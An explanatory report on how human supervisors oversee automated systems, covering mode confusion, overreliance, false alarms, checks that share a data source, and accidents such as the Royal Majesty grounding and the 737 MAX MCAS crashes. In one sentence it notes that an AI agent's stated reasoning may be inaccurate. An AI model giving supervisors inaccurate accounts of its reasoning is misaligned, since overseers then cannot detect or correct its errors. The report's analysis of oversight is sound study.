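# Transparency of automated systems to human supervisors, and how to balance it against system complexity

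## What supervising an automated system involves

A human supervisor watches an automated system work and can correct, override or stop it. Pilots supervise autopilots, control room staff supervise power stations and chemical plants, and drivers supervise cars that steer themselves. Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. The supervisor sets goals and checks results, while a computer continuously reads sensors, compares the readings with a target and acts to reduce any difference. Supervisors are useful only if they can tell when the computer has gone wrong, which depends on how much of the system's working they can see and how complex the system is.

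The name comes from an analogy with managing people. A manager gives general directions, and staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. A manager cannot watch everything the staff do, and the same is true of a person supervising an automated system.

On ships at present, a navigator judges the risk of collision personally, using radar, electronic charts and AIS, the radio signals that broadcast each ship's identity and position. *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2023) describes what changes when software takes over that job and the navigator only supervises it, perhaps from a control centre on shore. In one of the paper's mock-up radar displays, another vessel is approaching head-on. The display labels the supervised ship "give-way", meaning that it must keep clear, and shows its planned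 track for the next three six-minute steps, beginning with a 12-degree turn to starboard. The navigator has to decide whether to let that turn go ahead.

### The supervisor's tasks

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, divided supervisory control into five tasks. Each calls for somewhat different knowledge.

| Task | On the ship | What the supervisor must know |
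|---|---|---|
| Planning | Deciding in which waters the system may steer by itself | What the system can and cannot do, and which goals come first when they conflict |
| Instructing | Entering the route, the speed and the minimum passing distance | How the system turns commands into manoeuvres, and which mode (set of rules) it is following |
| Monitoring | Comparing the planned 12-degree turn with the traffic | What correct behaviour would look like at this moment |
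| Intervening | Ordering a different turn, or taking the helm | The present state of ship and traffic, how to disengage the system, and how to steer |
| Learning | Reviewing the encounter and changing the settings | What happened, and why the system acted as it did |

The tasks run at different speeds. Monitoring and small adjustments go on continually, an intervention leads to new instructions after a while, and the supervisor applies lessons from experience to the next plan only at long intervals. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) also gives a longer list, which separates monitoring from discovering that the system has failed or finished. This separation is useful because a navigator can look at a display for hours, as instructed, and still not notice that something on it is wrong.

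### Mental models, situation awareness and workload

To judge a system's behaviour, a supervisor needs some idea of how it should behave, which psychologists call a mental model. In Sheridan's account, this model covers the process under control, the surroundings and the objectives. The navigator needs to know how the ship turns and how the software picks a manoeuvre, where the other vessels and the shallows are, and how much delay is acceptable to stay further from them.

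Sheridan distinguished how definite a mental model is from how accurate it is. Suppose a navigator thinks that the system is equally likely to turn to starboard, turn to port, slow down or hold its course. The uncertainty is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A navigator who feels sure of a starboard turn has no uncertainty and so, on Sheridan's measure, has 2 bits of knowledge, even if the ship then turns to port. Accuracy, which Sheridan called calibration, needs a separate measure. One measure that Sheridan proposed is the relative entropy, Σ q log(q/p), where p is the probability that the navigator gives to each behaviour and q is the true probability. It is zero when the two match and grows as they diverge. If the navigator gives zero probability to something the system sometimes does, the sum is infinite. Sheridan thought this was the right answer, because under the standard rule for revising probabilities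 no amount of evidence can raise a belief from zero. A supervisor who is certain that a system cannot fail in a particular way will therefore find it hard to recognise that failure.

A mental model is fairly lasting, while situation awareness is the supervisor's grasp of what is happening now. Mica Endsley, a researcher in human factors (the study of how people work with equipment), divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving, understanding and projecting. A navigator, for example, perceives a ship marked in red on the radar, understands that it is on a collision course, and projects that a turn to starboard will bring another vessel uncomfortably close. Endsley (2023) explains in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* that the mental model supports all three levels, because it directs attention to the information that matters and lets people combine that information into a forecast.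 A navigator with a wrong model can therefore misread the situation even with every instrument in view.

People are also poor judges of their own awareness. Endsley cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies that found very little relationship between how aware people thought they were and how aware they actually were. Endsley also cites a survey of Tesla drivers in which 46% believed that the car's autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45% reported that they had become more complacent. Both may be true, since a driver who doesn't have to steer can look around more at some moments and stop paying attention at others. But drivers who can't tell when their attention has drifted won't know when to pay more attention.

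Attention takes effort, and people have a limited amount of it. Workload is the share that a task uses. More information about the system might increase workload, because the supervisor has more to read, or reduce it, because the supervisor no longer has to guess. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) give both arguments in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* and suspect that much depends on the design of the display. Automation also tends to make workload uneven, low for long stretches and then very high. Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, report from research on automated cars that people often need about 27 seconds to recover from another activity before they take control, in which time a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers 750 metres.

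### Misuse and disuse

Supervisors can rely on a system too much or too little. In a 1997 paper, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance "misuse" and neglect or underuse "disuse", terms the field still uses. For a single output, misuse means accepting it when it is wrong, and disuse means rejecting it when it is right.

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives real cases of people relying on automation too much and too little. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and by Lee and See's account the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit the controllers could have provided.

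False alarms are a common cause of disuse. Parasuraman and Riley point out that designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose that one in a thousand encounters at sea is dangerous, and that an alarm sounds in 99% of the dangerous encounters and 1% of the safe ones. Over 100,000 encounters, it will sound in 99 dangerous encounters and 999 safe ones, so a navigator who ignores it will be right about ten times out of eleven. This navigator needs a way to tell which alarms are real, and being told to trust the alarm more would not help much.

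Parasuraman and Riley also used the term "abuse" for automating a function without regard to its effect on the people involved, which makes the human job a by-product of the machine.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge describes a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and wants to eliminate them. The designer automates as much as possible, which leaves the operators with an arbitrary collection of the hardest tasks, those the designer could not work out how to automate. They must check that the system is running properly and take over when it is not.

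Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. Bainbridge cites studies of people changing the output of an industrial process from one level to another. Experienced operators did it smoothly with few actions, while inexperienced ones overshot and made the output swing around its target. An expert who has spent years watching an automatic controller may have become a novice again. When that person has to take over, something has probably gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling, which is hard for a novice. Knowledge also fades. People readily recall what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.

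The supervisor also lacks a feel for the current state of the process. Bainbridge observes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop one. Someone who must take over in an emergency has to act before learning what state the process is in.

Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Experiments on vigilance found that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An automatic alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

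Bainbridge argues that checking a computer's decisions is an impossible task for a plant operator. The plant's owners installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, weighing more factors more quickly and precisely, yet they ask the operator to check those decisions. Nobody can follow the computer's rules step by step in real time, so the operator can only judge whether the outcome looks acceptable, using the same judgement that the owners thought inadequate.

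"Impossible" is probably too strong as a general claim, because checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. A navigator can see that a planned track passes well clear of an oncoming ship without knowing how the software chose it or whether a better track existed. The argument applies fully where the supervisor cannot judge the outcome this way until it is too late. For those cases, Bainbridge concludes that if people must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to use methods and criteria they can follow, at a speed they can follow. Designers still find this requirement unwelcome, and it applies even when meeting it is technically less efficient.

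*Ironies of Automation* relies mostly on reasoning, backed by a modest number of studies from process plants and cockpits. Later experience supports its argument. Forty years on, Endsley finds reports of lost skills in aviation and automated driving, and sees the same problems carrying over to artificial intelligence. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

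### The automation conundrum

Endsley generalized this last observation as the automation conundrum. The more automation a system has, and the more reliable and robust that automation is, the less likely its supervisors are to be aware of critical information and able to take over when needed. "More automation" can mean that the system performs more functions, runs for longer, works at a higher level of automation or carries out longer sequences of tasks. Endsley attributes the loss of awareness to poor displays, to complacency and lapses in vigilance, and to the fact that people think less about a task when they only watch it than when they do it.

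Accident records fit this account. Endsley cites a study that found 26 automation-related accidents among major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had serious trouble understanding what the automation was doing and working with it correctly. Endsley also cites a review that found that inadequate understanding of the automation and poor transparency of its behaviour were two of the biggest factors behind such accidents and incidents. These records show how supervision fails, but not whether automation made flying more dangerous overall, because nobody can list the accidents it prevented.

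Despite the conundrum, making a system more reliable can reduce the number of errors that get through. Suppose a collision-avoidance system makes 10 errors in every 1,000 encounters and the navigator catches 8 of them, so 2 get through. An improved system makes one error per 1,000 encounters, and the navigator, now used to the system being right, catches only half. The navigator has become a worse supervisor, but only a quarter as many errors get through as before. This calculation doesn't account for how bad each error is. Endsley mentions Christopher Wickens's "lumberjack effect", in which automation improves routine performance but can make outcomes more catastrophic in unusual situations that it handles badly.

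The European Union's AI Act, as Saghafian and colleagues summarise it, requires that people who oversee high-risk AI systems be able to detect problems, avoid over-reliance and stop the system if necessary. A stop button meets the last requirement, but by Endsley's reasoning, detecting problems and avoiding over-reliance become harder as the system improves.

### Two meanings of "transparent"

An obvious response is to show supervisors more of what the system is doing, which most researchers call transparency. But the word has two nearly opposite uses, which van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir call "seeing-into" and "seeing-through".

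Seeing-into transparency lets the supervisor see what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. The mock-up radar display is transparent in this sense because it shows the planned track and a give-way label. Seeing-through transparency means that the operator does not notice the automation. Engineers who work on remotely operated robot arms, for example, call a system transparent when the operator can feel the object in the arm's grip and forget about the cameras, motors and software in between.

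In this report, transparency means the degree to which a supervisor can see what a system is doing, why, and what it will do next. Automation meant to work unnoticed is called "hidden by design". One control centre may well need both transparent and hidden systems. For example, a navigator on shore is better off not noticing the video link to the ship, but has to notice what the collision-avoidance software is about to do.

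Transparency in this sense gives a supervisor only knowledge. Saghafian and colleagues add that an overseer must have the power to intervene. Without that power, an overseer is like a navigator who can see a bad turn coming but cannot stop it.

Hiding what automation does can also be dangerous because, as Bainbridge pointed out, an automatic controller can mask a failure by compensating for its effects. If a ship's steering gear slowly weakens, an autopilot may hold the course by applying more and more rudder. The displayed heading stays steady, so the navigator sees nothing wrong until the rudder can turn no further. Bainbridge therefore wanted automation to monitor its own variables for unusual movements and to make its failures obvious.

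## Why a supervisor must understand how the system works

When an autopilot masks weakening steering gear, the rudder gauge still shows signs of trouble. But a navigator who doesn't know that the autopilot holds its course by moving the rudder may not realize that ten degrees of rudder in calm water is too much, and so may miss the chance to call an engineer while the ship can still steer.

Intervening helps only when the system is doing something wrong, so a supervisor first has to notice that it is. To notice, the supervisor must have expected the system to behave differently. In familiar conditions, that expectation can come from memory of how the system behaved before, but in unfamiliar conditions the supervisor has to work out what the system should do from some idea of how it works.

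A supervisor can sometimes intervene when needed without understanding the system. A navigator can take the helm in every narrow channel as a matter of routine, without noticing anything wrong, and an alarm can alert somebody who expected nothing. But both the routine and the alarm depend on someone having foreseen the problem, and a human supervisor is there largely to handle problems that nobody foresaw.

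Moses and Shamo (2013), in *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, treat a supervisor's knowledge at any moment as what the display shows, interpreted using a mental model. In one of their examples, a driver whose warning light for low brake fluid is off knows only that the fluid is above the critical level. If the light can fail, the driver does not know even that. No supervisor can know everything a complex system might do, because there are too many possible combinations of conditions. Moses and Shamo therefore require only that the supervisor's beliefs about the system be true and sufficient to recognise behaviour that breaks its specification.

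### Mode confusion

Mode confusion occurs when a person believes that a system is in one mode when it is in another, and so misreads its behaviour or gives it the wrong command. Typing with caps lock on by mistake is a minor example. The psychologist Donald Norman said that designers can produce such errors by making people do the same thing differently in different modes.

Caps lock is fairly harmless because it changes only when somebody presses the key, and the mistake shows on the screen at once. An airliner's flight management system, the computer that flies a route the pilots have programmed, can change mode by itself when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or to keep the aircraft within safe limits, and the consequences may not be visible for a long time (Sarter and Woods, 1993, *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*). Pilots can therefore end up in the wrong mode without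 touching anything, and their error is then failing to step in. When automation does something its supervisor did not expect, researchers call it an automation surprise.

One of Sarter and Woods's examples is the 1990 crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore, India. During the approach, a pilot selected a lower altitude. The aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude selected earlier, and in that band selecting a new altitude also switches the system to "open descent" mode. In this mode the engines go to idle, and the computer controls speed by raising or lowering the nose and does not apply the altitude limits that the crew programmed. The aircraft descended too fast and hit the ground short of the runway. Ten seconds before impact, the crew discovered what had happened, but it was too late to recover with the engines at idle. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not know the aircraft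 was inside the 200-foot band. A pilot who did not know this would have had no reason to expect a mode change or to check the display for one.

A display can make the confusion more likely. On one airliner of the time, pilots entered either a rate of descent or an angle of descent in the same window, where 2,500 feet a minute and 2.5 degrees looked almost the same. At an approach speed of 140 knots, a 2.5-degree path loses about 620 feet a minute, so a pilot who meant to set the angle but set the rate instead would descend about four times as fast as intended. Engineers can use formal methods to find some of these problems in a design, but pilots still have to deal with the rest.

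### What airline pilots knew about their automation

Sarter and Woods studied pilots of the Boeing 737-300 in three ways, starting with a questionnaire sent to 887 pilots at one airline. Of the 135 who replied, two thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Pilots with a surprise to report may have been more likely to reply, so these figures probably overstate how common the problem was, and the descriptions of particular incidents are more informative.

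In one incident, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The crew did so but left the old cruising altitude in the computer. At the point where the display showed the descent would begin, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 knots to 190. By the time the pilots had worked out why and started the descent, they were well above the planned path. The computer then commanded a descent of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to it, which set off an alert at air traffic control. Another 28 reports concerned mode changes that the pilots had not commanded.

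Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews train for this aircraft in 15 simulator sessions. The crews soon learned the standard procedures, which the training taught as "recipes". In the later sessions, their mistakes and questions were mostly about how the parts of the system affected one another.

In the third study, 20 pilots each flew a simulated hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in service and averaged about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits, while six were finishing their training. Sarter and Woods built situations and questions into the flight to test what the pilots understood. Fewer than six of the 20 had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route, but the pilots did much worse on less routine ones.

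| Situation | What the pilot had to know | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a take-off at 40 knots | Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes the levers forward again unless the pilot disconnects it | 4 of 20 disconnected it without prompting, and one of those did not know why |
| Starting the final approach | The aircraft will not descend until the pilot selects a lower altitude | 8 of 20 forgot, and the aircraft surprised them by staying level |
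| Leaving approach mode to avoid traffic | Only three actions switch the mode off | 3 of 20 knew all three, and 7 knew none |
| Losing the radio signal that guides the descent | The aircraft continues down at its present rate | About half knew this |

When the radio signal failed, its indicator disappeared from the display. Some pilots looking straight at the display took several minutes to notice. A missing indicator warns only pilots who expect to see it. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* makes the same point about later studies of pilots' eye movements: a pilot can look at an indication without being aware of it or understanding it.

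The pilots only described how they would abandon the take-off, and some might have managed better with the levers moving under their hands. Two said they would hold the levers back "just in case". Sarter and Woods doubt that pilots who did not expect the levers to advance would be ready to hold them.

Earl Wiener, who had surveyed pilots of the Boeing 757 a few years earlier, said that the three most common questions in such cockpits were "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?" Sarter and Woods added a fourth, how in the world the aircraft had got into that mode. A display can answer the first question by naming the active mode, but the name helps with the others only if the pilot knows what makes the computer enter and leave that mode.

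Sarter and Woods blame both the gaps in pilots' mental models of the automation and displays that gave too little feedback. These problems reinforce each other, because pilots who cannot see what the automation is doing have little chance to correct their misunderstanding of it. These studies therefore cannot separate the effect of understanding from the effect of the display. Separating them requires an experiment in which everyone uses the same display but only some people learn how the system works.

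### Testing whether an explanation helps

*The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (Kieras and Bovair, 1983; also published as a journal article in 1984) describes an experiment of this kind. Forty people learned to make a light flash on a small panel with a switch, a knob, two buttons and four lights. Everyone received the same training in ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions.

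Half of the participants learned the procedures by rote. The other half first studied a diagram and a few pages of text that described the panel as the controls for the "phaser", a weapon on the starship *Enterprise* from *Star Trek*. Power flowed from the ship through a booster into two stores. The knob selected a store, and a button released its power into the phaser. This group had to pass a quiz on the explanation before training began.

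| Measure | With the explanation | By rote |
|---|---|---|
| Average training time per procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Correct responses, all three tests | 80% | 67% |
| Correct responses after one week | 79% | 71% |
| Use of a shortcut after one week, where one existed | 48% | 16% |
| Average time to carry out a procedure as taught | 16.8 seconds | 20.1 seconds |

People took 1,141 seconds on average to learn the explanation, which saved them about 760 seconds of training. They spent about 380 seconds more in total, and would make up that time only if they kept using the device.

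The explanation did not help with every malfunction, and a supervisor with a correct model of a system can still reason to a wrong conclusion. In one malfunction, the phaser itself was broken. A light showed that the main power store was working, so switching to the other store was pointless, but most people in both groups tried it. After a week, going by Kieras and Bovair's percentages, only 2 of the 18 people with the explanation handled this fault correctly, compared with 4 of the 19 who had learned by rote. People with the explanation were also more likely to decide that the device could not work and give up without pressing the button.

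In a second experiment, ten people had to work out the procedures for themselves while thinking aloud. On their first run through the malfunctions, the five who had studied the explanation needed an average of 9.2 actions per malfunction, compared with 23.1 for the five who had not. Those without the explanation searched by trial and error, and some decided that the device behaved at random or that the experimenters were tricking them.

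*A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model* (Kieras, 1984) tested which kinds of information in the explanation mattered. Thirty people had to work out the procedures. Some were taught which control connected to which part and which paths the power took. The others were not, though some of them read about the invented physics of the phaser and the general principles behind it. People who knew the connections needed an average of 6.3 actions, compared with 21.0 for those who did not. The *Star Trek* story made no significant difference.

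Kieras and Bovair conclude that an explanation of how a device works helps when people can use it to infer what to do. The explanation can be superficial and incomplete as long as it supports those inferences. Participants in these experiments operated a simple device and did not have to catch an automated system's errors. The finding probably carries over to supervisors, though, because predicting what an autopilot will do next also requires knowing what causes what.

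### Is a track record enough?

People use telephones without knowing how the network connects their calls, as Kieras and Bovair themselves point out. Perhaps supervisors could also manage without knowing how a system works, if they knew how often it is right and what errors it typically makes. They could then watch for those errors and otherwise leave it alone.

This objection is largely correct for familiar situations. After a week, the people who had learned the panel by rote still handled the two normal situations correctly 95% and 87% of the time, compared with 99% and 97% for those who had the explanation. In the second experiment, the people without the explanation needed about as few actions by their third run as the others did by their second. They could see at once whether the light flashed, and mistakes had no consequences. Experience helped the airline pilots in a similar way.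 Five of the six trainees entered a new target at least once and forgot to activate the mode that would make the aircraft follow it, but only two of the 14 experienced pilots did. A pilot who makes this mistake finds out when the aircraft fails to respond.

A track record is much weaker evidence about rare conditions than about common ones. Suppose a ship's collision-avoidance software has handled 1,000 encounters without an error. If the encounters were independent and alike, a supervisor can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.3%, because at that rate 1,000 encounters in a row without an error would happen only about one time in twenty (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If ten of those encounters were in fog, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 26% for the error rate in fog (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). If none were among sea ice, the record sets no limit on the error rate there.

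A record also applies to only one version of a system. During Sarter and Woods's survey, the airline was running three slightly different versions of the flight software. Pilots made 54 reports of trouble entering data, mostly because a format that one version accepted did not work in another.

Long experience does not make up for a lack of exposure to rare events either. The experienced pilots did much better than the trainees on only three of the simulator tasks, which did not include abandoning a take-off. One pilot told the researchers afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots seldom have to abandon a take-off, so flying had given them little chance to discover the gap in their knowledge.

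A supervisor needs some knowledge of how the system works even to rely on its track record. Defenders of the track record reasonably argue that supervisors should take over whenever conditions differ from those in the record. But any two encounters at sea differ in some way, so the supervisor has to judge which differences matter. Fog matters a great deal if the software finds other vessels with cameras, and much less if it uses radar. A navigator who does not know which it uses cannot tell whether 990 encounters in clear weather are any guide to the next one in fog.

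### Three depths of knowledge

Much of this disagreement goes away once one separates what a system does, under which conditions it fails, and by what internal process it works. The collision-avoidance software might look like this at each depth:

| Depth | Example | Tasks that need it |
|---|---|---|
| What it does | It turns to starboard for a ship coming head-on, and keeps at least a mile away | Instructing, and monitoring in familiar conditions |
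| When it fails | It often misses small wooden boats in heavy rain | Planning where to use it and when to watch it closely |
| How it works | It predicts where each vessel will go by assuming that it keeps its present course and speed | Monitoring in unfamiliar conditions, intervening after a malfunction, and learning from incidents |

A track record can supply most of the first two depths, but only for conditions that have already come up. The third lets a supervisor predict a failure that has never happened. A navigator who knows about the constant-speed assumption can foresee that the software will misjudge a ferry that is about to slow down for its berth, even if the software has never encountered one. After a near miss with a ferry, the navigator also knows that the problem was not just bad luck and will recur with the next ferry.

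A supervisor sometimes needs only the first depth of understanding to intervene. A navigator, for example, can take the helm knowing only how to switch the software off. Intervening in the abandoned take-off is harder, because pulling back the levers looks like taking control but isn't, and only someone who knows how the automatic throttle behaves below 64 knots can tell.

Supervisors do not need an engineer's level of detail at the third depth. According to Kieras's result, the useful part is how the components connect. A navigator needs to know which inputs feed the prediction, which assumptions about other vessels the software uses and what makes it change mode, but can leave the radar's electronics to the people who repair them. For a very complex system, even the connections may be too much to learn. Kieras and Bovair warn that a model of such a system could be so complicated that learning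 it brings no advantage.

Supervisors must also be able to use what they know at the right moment. Three of the 20 pilots in the simulator had not disconnected the automatic throttle, even though they could describe how it works during take-off. Psychologists call this inert knowledge. Sarter and Woods conclude that pilots must learn how to work the system as well as how it works, by practising with it in the situations where the knowledge matters.

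## Why a supervisor needs access to the system's information sources

A navigator who knows that the collision-avoidance software uses cameras to find other vessels can predict that it will do badly in fog. But to judge whether the software has the right position for a particular ferry ahead, the navigator needs evidence about that ferry, such as a radar echo, an AIS signal or a sighting from the window.

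A supervisor can't judge most outputs without seeing the information behind them. For example, "Turn 12 degrees to starboard" looks the same whether or not the software has located the other ships correctly. Supervisors can judge some outputs without that information, such as the solution to an equation, which anyone can check by substituting it back, or a command to descend at 6,000 feet a minute, which is suspicious whatever produced it.

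### What a supervisor can do with the output alone

Suppose a system is wrong 10% of the time, and its supervisor sees only the outputs, which all look equally plausible. The supervisor will be right most often by accepting every output, but then the supervision adds nothing. Rejecting one in ten at random would lower the share of correct verdicts from 90% to 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The same reasoning applies to any system that is right more often than not.

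If accepting a wrong output does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the best policy in this example is to reject everything. A supervisor who does that adds nothing either, since the owners could switch the system off instead. A supervisor is useful only if they treat some outputs differently from others, and doing that well requires information that tends to differ between right and wrong outputs.

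An independent check, such as a second sensor, can supply it. Let the check flag 90% of wrong outputs and, by mistake, 10% of right ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, 100 are wrong and the check flags 90 of them. It also flags 90 of the 900 right ones. So half of the 180 flagged outputs are wrong, and only 10 of the 820 unflagged ones are. As probabilities:

P(wrong | flag) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 50%

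P(wrong | no flag) = (0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 1.2%

The check does not by itself make the supervisor's verdicts more accurate. A supervisor who rejects every flagged output gives 900 correct verdicts out of 1,000, the same number as one who accepts everything. The first supervisor accepts only 10 wrong outputs instead of 100, but rejects 90 right ones. This is better wherever errors do more harm than delays.

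The result is much better if the supervisor can investigate the 180 flagged cases instead of rejecting them all. If the investigation always finds the truth, only 10 errors remain and no correct output is lost. But to investigate, the supervisor needs to see the information the system based its output on. Without it, the supervisor can do no better than a coin toss at judging whether a flagged output is wrong.

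### Checks that share a source

This calculation assumes that the check still works when the system's own data are bad. If the check and the system use the same faulty source, the check is no more likely to flag the resulting wrong output than a right one. The table shows how the example changes when some of the system's errors come from such a shared source.

| Errors that come from a shared source | Wrong outputs flagged, out of 100 | Chance of error after a flag | Chance of error without a flag |
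|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 50% | 1.2% |
| Half | 50 | 36% | 5.8% |
| All | 10 | 10% | 10% |

In the bottom row, the check is useless because its agreement with the system leaves the chance of error at 10%, where it was before the check. Agreement looks the same to the supervisor in every row, so the supervisor can't tell how much it lowers the chance of error without knowing where the system and the check each get their data.

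When a system's explanation of its output names the sources, the supervisor knows where to look. But even an accurate explanation is not an independent check on the output, and an AI agent's stated reasoning may be inaccurate.

### The valve light at Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania opened to let off pressure and then stuck open. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. But the light showed only whether the valve was receiving power to open, so it would have gone out whether or not the valve closed.

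Cooling water escaped through the valve for more than two hours, and part of the reactor core melted. The operators did have a source of information that did not depend on the command, a thermometer on the pipe downstream of the valve. It read high, as it should have with the valve open. But the operators knew that an earlier leak had been keeping the pipe hot for weeks, so they attributed the reading to that leak.

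### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

Lee and See give the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as a case of overreliance. The ship had a backup check that fits the bottom row of the table. In *On Your Watch*, Lützhöft and Dekker (2002) reconstruct the voyage from the crew's point of view. The ship left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995. Within an hour, the cable to its satellite navigation antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates the ship's position from its last known position and its heading and speed. It could not allow for the wind and current that were pushing the ship off its route.

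The receiver beeped like a digital watch for less than a second, while the bridge was busy. It then showed the codes "DR" and "SOL" on a small screen behind a curtain, in characters about a sixth of the size of the position figures. It kept sending positions to the autopilot under the same label as genuine satellite positions, because the two devices came from different manufacturers and followed different versions of a communication standard.

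As a safeguard against bad positions, the autopilot made its own estimate by dead reckoning and was supposed to sound an alarm if the receiver's position differed. But both estimates used the ship's compass and speed log, and the autopilot regularly reset its starting point to the receiver's position. The two estimates always matched, so no alarm sounded.

On the evening of 10 June, when the ship was due to enter the shipping lanes leading to Boston, the first officer saw a radar echo exactly where the electronic map showed the first buoy. The echo came from a different buoy about 15 miles from the right one, and the map was misaligned because it used the receiver's incorrect position. The officer probably believed that two independent sources had confirmed the ship's position. The ship ran aground off Nantucket at 22:25, more than 33 hours after the cable came loose (Lee and See's figure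 of 24 hours is too low). The US National Transportation Safety Board put the error at about 17 miles in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). It reported that none of the 1,509 people aboard was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The officers had an independent source of position near the satellite receiver, a receiver for Loran-C, which is a land-based radio navigation system. Several officers claimed to have checked both displays, but they plotted only the satellite receiver's position on the chart. Lützhöft and Dekker point out that it is hard to judge the distance between two positions from rows of figures. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the cruise line lists the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge first among the probable causes. Lützhöft and Dekker object that this only restates what the officers failed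 to do, when nothing they noticed gave them a reason to act differently. Both accounts can be right, because plotting the Loran-C position every hour would very likely have exposed the error, but officers who had seen the satellite receiver work well for years had little motive to keep up that routine.

### What MCAS did on the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people according to the accident reports. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both cases, software acted on a false reading from one sensor. Most pilots had never heard of this software when the MAX entered service.

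The sensor measures the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle becomes too large, the aircraft stalls, meaning that its wings lose lift and it starts to fall. Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and had to mount them further forward and higher up. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) explains that this made the nose tend to rise further when it was already high. The control column also became lighter in a steep test turn, when US rules require a smooth feel. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps up and the angle of attack became too large, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

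Every 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time, alternating between flights. An earlier MCAS, on a military tanker, used two sensors. It could move the stabiliser only once per activation, and the pilot could override it by pulling back on the stick, whereas the airliner's version could activate repeatedly. In March 2016, Boeing extended the airliner's MCAS to lower speeds and raised the maximum stabiliser movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

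A Boeing engineer asked in December 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, another engineer asked what would happen if the sensor's reading was faulty. A colleague answered that MCAS would shut down immediately, but it did not shut down on either of the flights that crashed.

MCAS was meant for conditions that airliners almost never meet, so when it did act, a broken sensor was a likely reason. Its track record would still have been excellent by most measures, because it correctly did nothing on nearly every flight. Suppose that in a million flights, an aircraft really comes close to a stall once, and on another flight a sensor wrongly reports a stall. MCAS behaves correctly on 999,999 flights, but it is wrong on one of the two flights where it acts. A pilot who feels it push the nose down needs to know whether the angle of attack is really high,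 and can't learn that from the overall record.

### What Boeing left out of the cockpit and the manuals

The 737 MAX was supposed to have an alert for this kind of fault. The message "AOA DISAGREE" was to appear if the two angle-of-attack sensors differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. The alert was standard equipment, but a software change in 2015 made it work only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack dial, which fewer than 20% of them had.

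Boeing discovered this in August 2017, three months after airlines began flying the MAX. It decided to wait until 2020 to fix it and told neither the airlines nor the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation. A manual that Boeing supplied to Lion Air in August 2018 still described the alert as working. Pilots are worse off believing they have a working alert when they don't than knowing they have none, because the alert's silence seems to confirm that the sensors agree.

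The effects of a failed sensor confused the crew of flight 610, and the House committee reports that Boeing acknowledged the alert would help a crew understand those effects. Boeing and the FAA still maintained that the alert was not critical to safety. Boeing added that it did not call for any particular action by the crew, which is true of the alert alone, since a pilot who sees it still has to decide what to do.

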